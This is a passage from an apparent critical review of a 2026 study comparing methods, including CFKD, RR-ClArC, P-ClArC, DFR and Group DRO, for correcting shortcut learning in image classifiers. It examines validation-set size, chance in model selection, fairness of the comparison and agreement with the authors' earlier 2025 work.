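On symmetric Smiling, the second problem seems to have been the main one. Delzer and Bender looked at the 20 RR-ClArC models with the best validation scores. One of them did almost as well on the test set as the best model with true labels, so a good correction was possible with the noisy labels. But the model with the highest validation score was a different one, and it reached only 57.0%. On Follicles with SpRAy labels, choosing by validation score was hardly better than choosing at random.

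A developer could therefore gain a lot by checking a few dozen validation labels by hand, even if SpRAy supplies the rest, though the researchers did not test this.

### Two validation images per group

Every dataset except Follicles has only two validation images per small group, so even with correct labels, one of these images changes average group accuracy by 12.5 points. Delzer and Bender chose so few to imitate fields such as medicine where examples are scarce. They argue that earlier studies made model selection too easy by using validation sets with many images from the small groups.

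The problem grows with the number of models to choose from. For P-ClArC, the researchers searched over 13 positions for the projection, two classes from which to compute the CAV, two types of CAV and three ways of pooling activations, up to 156 combinations. A model that classifies only 30% of the images in the two small groups correctly has a 0.8% chance of getting all four validation images right. Among 156 such models with independent errors, there is about a 72% chance that at least one gets all four right. Real models make similar errors, so the true figure is probably lower, but a long search clearly makes it more likely that the chosen model did well by luck.

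The results contain signs of this. For P-ClArC on asymmetric Blond, projecting at layer 1 gave the best validation score, but projecting at layer 6 gave the best test score. On Follicles, P-ClArC did better with SpRAy labels (78.3%) than with true ones (76.6%) because a CAV made from classifier weights was chosen for its validation score. A pattern CAV with otherwise identical settings would have reached 81.1%.

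The Squares results help estimate how much of the variation is chance. The two sets of labels were almost identical there, yet RR-ClArC's scores differed by 7 points on the symmetric version and P-ClArC's by 9 on the asymmetric version. A difference of that size between two methods on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that one is better. The researchers also trained only one starting network per dataset, so the results don't show how the ranking would vary between networks. CFKD's average lead over DFR and Group DRO is large enough to take seriously, but its five-point lead over RR-ClArC is less certain.

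### Was the comparison fair?

The design put DFR at a disadvantage. DFR's inventors recommend retraining the last layer on images that were not used to train the network. Delzer and Bender wanted every method to have the same data, so they reused 32 training images, eight from each group. In most cases the network had already memorised all of them, so its loss was close to zero and DFR had almost nothing to learn from. On Follicles, the network initially classified only 81.6% of the retraining images correctly, and DFR gained ten points, its best result. The study therefore shows only that DFR does poorly without fresh data.

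Group DRO was at a similar disadvantage, because developers normally use it to train a network from scratch, whereas this test used it to correct one that had already memorised the small groups.

CFKD had a considerable advantage because its teacher was another neural network, the *oracle*, which the researchers had trained on a version of the data with groups of equal size. This version lacked the accidental correlation, and the oracle's judgments passed some of what it had learned from it to the corrected network. A developer with such data could train the final model on it directly and would not need CFKD.

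The researchers use the oracle in place of a human expert, which is reasonable for a task like recognising a smile. It is less clear that a person could judge altered images of cancer tissue. The work is also substantial, since four counterfactuals for each of 1,000 images make 4,000 pairs to judge, which would take about five and a half hours at five seconds a pair.

The other methods also had outside help when they used the true artifact labels, because those labels come from someone who knows the artifact. They lost this help when they used SpRAy labels, while CFKD kept its oracle. CFKD also avoided the unreliable validation scores by selecting models on *feedback accuracy*, the share of counterfactuals that the teacher accepts as real changes of class. This measure draws on hundreds of judgments instead of a handful of images. That may be a real strength of the method, but it again depends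 on the quality of the teacher.

Some choices worked against CFKD. The researchers ran it for one round, mostly with default settings, because generating the images takes so much computing, but they searched extensively for good settings for P-ClArC and RR-ClArC.

Sidney Bender, one of the study's two authors, is also an inventor of CFKD, so a replication by an unconnected group would be useful, especially for the ranking of CFKD. This concern applies less to the findings about SpRAy and model selection, and the researchers deserve credit for openly reporting the failure on Camelyon17.

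### The earlier case for CFKD

Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, compared CFKD with the same four corrections on the same five kinds of data. They report that CFKD outperformed the alternatives across different dataset sizes and strengths of correlation, and also when they started from a large pretrained model. In the 2026 results, however, CFKD did not improve average group accuracy on asymmetric Camelyon17, and RR-ClArC scored slightly better on two other datasets. Both researchers on the 2026 study also worked on the 2025 one, so the broad agreement between the two studies is not independent confirmation.

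The earlier paper gives three reasons why DFR and similar methods should struggle: group labels are often unavailable, a few images cannot represent a whole group, and each additional artifact divides the data further. With two classes, one artifact produces four groups and three artifacts produce 16. The 2026 study supports the first two reasons. It tested only one artifact at a time, so it provides no evidence about data with several artifacts, where CFKD might have its greatest advantage.

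Bender and colleagues also argue that relevance maps miss some kinds of shortcut, such as sensitivity to an object's size, to a colour profile or to the absence of a feature. The SpRAy labels in the 2026 study partly support this. They were poor or missing for the hospitals' colour casts, but for follicle size, 63% to 97% of the labels in each group were correct, so the maps did contain some information about size.

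CFKD might help simply because it adds many new images. The 2025 comparison controls for this with DiffAug, which uses the same generative model to vary images without regard to the network's mistakes. The 2026 study has no such control, so its results alone cannot separate the benefit of the teacher's corrections from that of a larger training set.
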